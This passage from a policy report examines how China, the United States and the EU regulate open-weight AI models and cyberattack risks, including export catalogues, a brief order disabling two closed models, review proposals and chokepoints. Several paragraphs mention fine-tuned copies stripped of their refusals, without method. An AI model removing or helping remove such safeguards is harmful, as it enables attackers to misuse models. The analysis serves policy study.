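This method would overstate the effect of open weights if attackers took several months to learn to use the closed models, because some of the later rise would have happened anyway. Researchers could check for this by repeating the comparison with several abilities and several pairs of models. They would also have to choose abilities that no new attack tool had made easier in the same months.

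Agencies don't yet publish attack counts in enough detail to compare attacks that used open-weight models with those that used closed ones. Incident reports would have to record what skills the attack required, whether the attacker used AI and, where investigators could establish it, which model was used and whether a company hosted it. The last two details would often be unknown, but the proportion of unknowns would show how far to trust the known cases.

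Companies that host open-weight models could soon supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse of their own services, and companies that host DeepSeek or GLM models can keep the same kind of records. If these hosts reported how many attackers they banned, and investigators checked whether those attackers later ran private copies, researchers could begin to estimate how much of the harm involves models that nobody can supervise.

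## What governments have done about open weights

Companies that host models supply most of the evidence about misuse and are the easiest for a government to regulate. When someone runs a private copy, there is no provider for a regulator to instruct. A government worried about published weights therefore has to act either on the developer before release or, afterwards, on the websites, hosting companies, computers and people involved in using the model.

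No major government appears to have banned developers from publishing capable general-purpose models. China has proposed requiring licenses for some releases, but would grant them automatically. American export rules mostly don't cover published material. The European Union exempts all but the most powerful open models from some duties.

### China's draft export catalogue

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those China bans or restricts from export. Twenty-three concern AI, according to China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26.

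Two of the AI entries directly concern attack software. One would ban the export of technology that uses AI to write malicious code and produce variants of it. The other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws by requiring a licence. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said attackers could use the banned technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and warned of harm to China and humanity if hostile non-state groups obtained it.

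The ministries treat flaw-finding, which maintainers need, more leniently than producing harmful programs, but a general coding model can do both. The spokesperson said that most entries have specific technical limits, but did not explain how officials would decide whether a general model counts as malicious-code technology. The ban is much more likely to cover only systems built to produce malicious code than every model capable of it, because the same ministry says it wants to encourage open release. The narrow reading would exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, while the broad one would cover nearly every strong coding model.

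Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that under the draft, the ministries would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, is above the limit. But size is a crude measure of danger, because Kimi K3 has as many weights as K3.1 Pro and did far worse in Moonshot's exploit test.

### Publishing weights as an export

The spokesperson's answers imply that the ministry regards publishing weights as an export, since publication would otherwise need no licence. The ministry promises automatic licences for technology exports that take the form of open-sourcing AI, and says companies could in practice export as soon as they report. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

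For a model on the restricted list, the treatment depends on how foreigners get to use it:

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app or website | Outside the controls on exporting models |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on exporting models |
| Newly published weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
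| Other local installation abroad | Export, which needs a licence |

This order makes more sense as industrial policy than as a measure aimed only at misuse. It lets Chinese models spread while giving the government a say when a particular foreign company acquires the technology. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, even though it knows the customer and could write conditions into the contract. If it gave the same weights to everyone in the world, it would get the licence automatically.

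Since October 16, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any listed technology, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

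It is unclear from the notice whether publishing weights triggers registration. A public licence does allow people abroad to use the technology, which seems to fit the second case. But the form requires the recipient's identity, the destination and the expected value of the export, and a developer that posts weights for anyone to download can't provide the first two. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 19 days after the registration duty took effect. Even if Moonshot had to register, the notice only requires companies to provide information and includes no procedure for refusing an export.

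The public comment period closed on November 15. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the automatic licences are still a proposal and the temporary registration duty still applies.

### Why Beijing has let releases continue

The October draft is less strict than some ideas officials had discussed earlier. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks in which the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. Overseas customers could still have used the models through hosted services. Chinese companies would have kept supervision of the models, but foreign users would have lost most of what they value in open weights.

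China has practical reasons not to go that far. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China can't accumulate chips as fast as the United States, so it compensates by releasing models that developers around the world improve. Publishing weights also lets foreign users supply their own computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies told visitors the government had not pressed them to close their models, but it suggests that support for open weights is less durable than the companies think.

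Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted, and that officials had therefore not seen DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitored the Chinese internet closely, and considered cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. At the time, government testers had found the leading Chinese models well behind American ones at cyberattacks. Z.ai published the much stronger GLM-5.3 about two weeks later, and the October draft still promised automatic licences.

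### American export law and published material

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) places commercial AI among the dual-use technologies that the Act allows the government to control, and counts AI's open-source nature as a complication.

US export regulations generally do not cover published software, which is software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on a website open to all. An American company can therefore post weights publicly for anyone in the world to download. If it instead sent the same file privately to one foreign customer, the transfer would be subject to the regulations and might need a licence.

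The exemption is meant to let scientists and programmers share their work without permission, but it has exceptions. The department still controls some published encryption software unless the developer notifies the government. Since 2020 it has also controlled files that let a 3D printer make a gun, even when someone posts them online. The department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models.

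Such an exception would probably be challenged in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Both courts reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Nobody can read weights that way, so the government would have a better argument for restricting them than it had for encryption.

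In January 2025 the Biden administration announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The forum post *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls* noted that the rule excluded open-weight models. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting them would achieve little when foreigners could download a better model. Each stronger open release, from any country, would have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

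### The order that switched off two closed models

The US government's most forceful action so far affected closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

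The department had revoked the order by July 6, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen. The licence requirement was therefore in force for at most 24 days.

The order's legal basis is open to question. In June, the American government was in effect treating hosted access to Anthropic's models as an export, but customers never receive the weights. They send text to a server and get text back. The department had earlier advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on a server does not export the software. China's ministries took the same view in October, when they left hosted access out of their draft.

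The episode shows how much more a government can do about a closed model than about an open-weight one. A single letter to Anthropic ended all authorised use. If the company had already published the weights, the same letter could have stopped further official downloads and the company's own service, but not the use of existing copies.

The order also showed that customers of closed models can lose access even when they are not the target. American hospitals and banks were cut off along with everyone else. That gives security teams a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, much as Hugging Face advised after closed models refused to help it in July. If governments often interrupt hosted models but leave published ones alone, they will push cautious users towards models that are harder to supervise.

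### Review before release

On June 2, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that included a voluntary review for advanced AI models. Because the review is voluntary, a developer can publish an open-weight model without taking part, or after getting a worrying result.

The government can also test open-weight models itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Defenders learned from the tests what these models could do, but no American official had the power to delay either release.

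People who want any review to include open models point out that nobody can recall published weights. A review limited to closed models would cover only the models that developers can still repair after release. It would also give a company that expected a bad result a reason to release the weights instead of hosting the model.

Opponents of a review worry about the cost of testing, which few universities could afford. Thousands of people may also publish fine-tuned versions of one model, and it is unclear which of them should submit theirs. Opponents also expect a voluntary review to become compulsory in practice, since a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse.

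Lawmakers can address some of these objections by exempting small developers, covering only the original model and setting a deadline for the reviewers. They can do less about foreign competition. If Moonshot or DeepSeek has already published a better model, the main effect of holding back an American one is that its developer loses customers.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Developers of open weights objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, so legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Developers of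 open weights can meet these requirements, but the law does not let the state approve or refuse a release.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered several bills that would affect open weights, and they target very different people.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Because publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it, the bill would give the government a say before the weights became public. The government could not in practice enforce it against a Chinese developer that posts weights from Beijing.

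Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that this could make it illegal for Americans to download DeepSeek's weights. Foreign attackers would ignore such a law, and criminals in the United States already break more serious ones, but defenders would obey it. A company in Hugging Face's position could not legally have used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack.

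The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from using models made by companies in China and other rival states. This would protect agencies from hidden flaws or leaks, but it would not affect what attackers do with the same models.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of restricted American chips through the cloud, as well as the export of those chips. This could make the largest open-weight models harder to run, whoever published them, but only for users who depend on restricted chips.

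Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lobbying continued into the last weeks of the session. On December 2, Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on this subject among the major powers. It has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including a foreign company that offers it there as a free download.

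Developers of open models have fewer duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
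| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers lifted the documentation duties for open models because people can already examine such a model, and its developer must have published information about its design and use. The copyright and training-data duties remain because published weights do not reveal what data the model was trained on.

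The EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights does not show whether it is safe. The preamble adds a practical reason, which is that developers may find it harder to comply once the weights are out, and it asks those planning an open release to notify the Commission early. The Act thus includes a version of the argument that releasing weights is irreversible.

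The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A common estimate of training calculations is

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per step × tokens of training text

Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per step. It would cross the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a developer of a model like Kimi K3 could easily exceed 16 trillion. Moonshot has not disclosed its figure. The EU's measure has the advantage of rising with extra training, unlike China's count of weights, but it is still only a rough guide to danger. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

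The exemption also excludes some models that are commonly called "open". Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the licence must let anyone use, change and distribute the model, and it can't make large users sign a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement, so Moonshot would owe the full documentation even if its model fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

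Under the same guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model usually counts as the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes far less, so someone who posts a copy altered in this way would normally have no developer's duties under the Act, though other laws may still apply.

If a model proves dangerous, the European Commission can order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the developer of an open model can take down only the copies it hosts. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or sales in Europe.

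### Where law can still act

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it can do once weights are public | Models published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft catalogue | Companies exporting technology from China | Nothing, because it exempts public technology | Not covered |
| American export regulations | Exporters of controlled technology | Very little, because published software is generally exempt | Little effect on weights already public |
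| The June 12 order | Anthropic | Would have stopped official access, but not copies | Not covered |
| American voluntary review | Developers that agree to take part | Warn defenders | Covered only if the developer agrees |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models in the EU | Make the developer stop distributing the model | Covered if offered in the EU |

All five act mainly on developers. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning points that many users have to pass through. The strongest chokepoint is the period before publication, because a single company still holds the weights, but a government can use it only for developers within its reach.

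Download sites are a weaker chokepoint. A government could require Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model, or copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests. People would still share the files elsewhere, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. Removal might deter an amateur who doesn't know where else to look, but not an organised gang.

Regulating hosting companies is more promising, but none of the five measures in the table requires a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model to check its customers or watch for attacks. Such a requirement would apply to models published anywhere, as long as the host was under the government's jurisdiction. It would affect the many attackers who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. Some attackers would move to hosts in other countries, and hosts would have the same difficulty as closed providers in telling defenders from intruders.

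In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule could help investigators identify who rented the machines used in an attack, even if the cloud company never saw what the model was doing. Export controls on chips can restrict large-scale use, but Kimi K3 can run on one server, and it is much harder to stop one server from crossing a border than the equipment for a data centre. Neither measure would affect models that run on a laptop.

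Finally, governments can regulate users, and every major power already makes it a crime to break into other people's computers. These laws apply whether the intruder used an open-weight model, a closed one or none, so a new ban on misusing open weights would add little. The harder problem for police is finding attackers and arresting those who live abroad.
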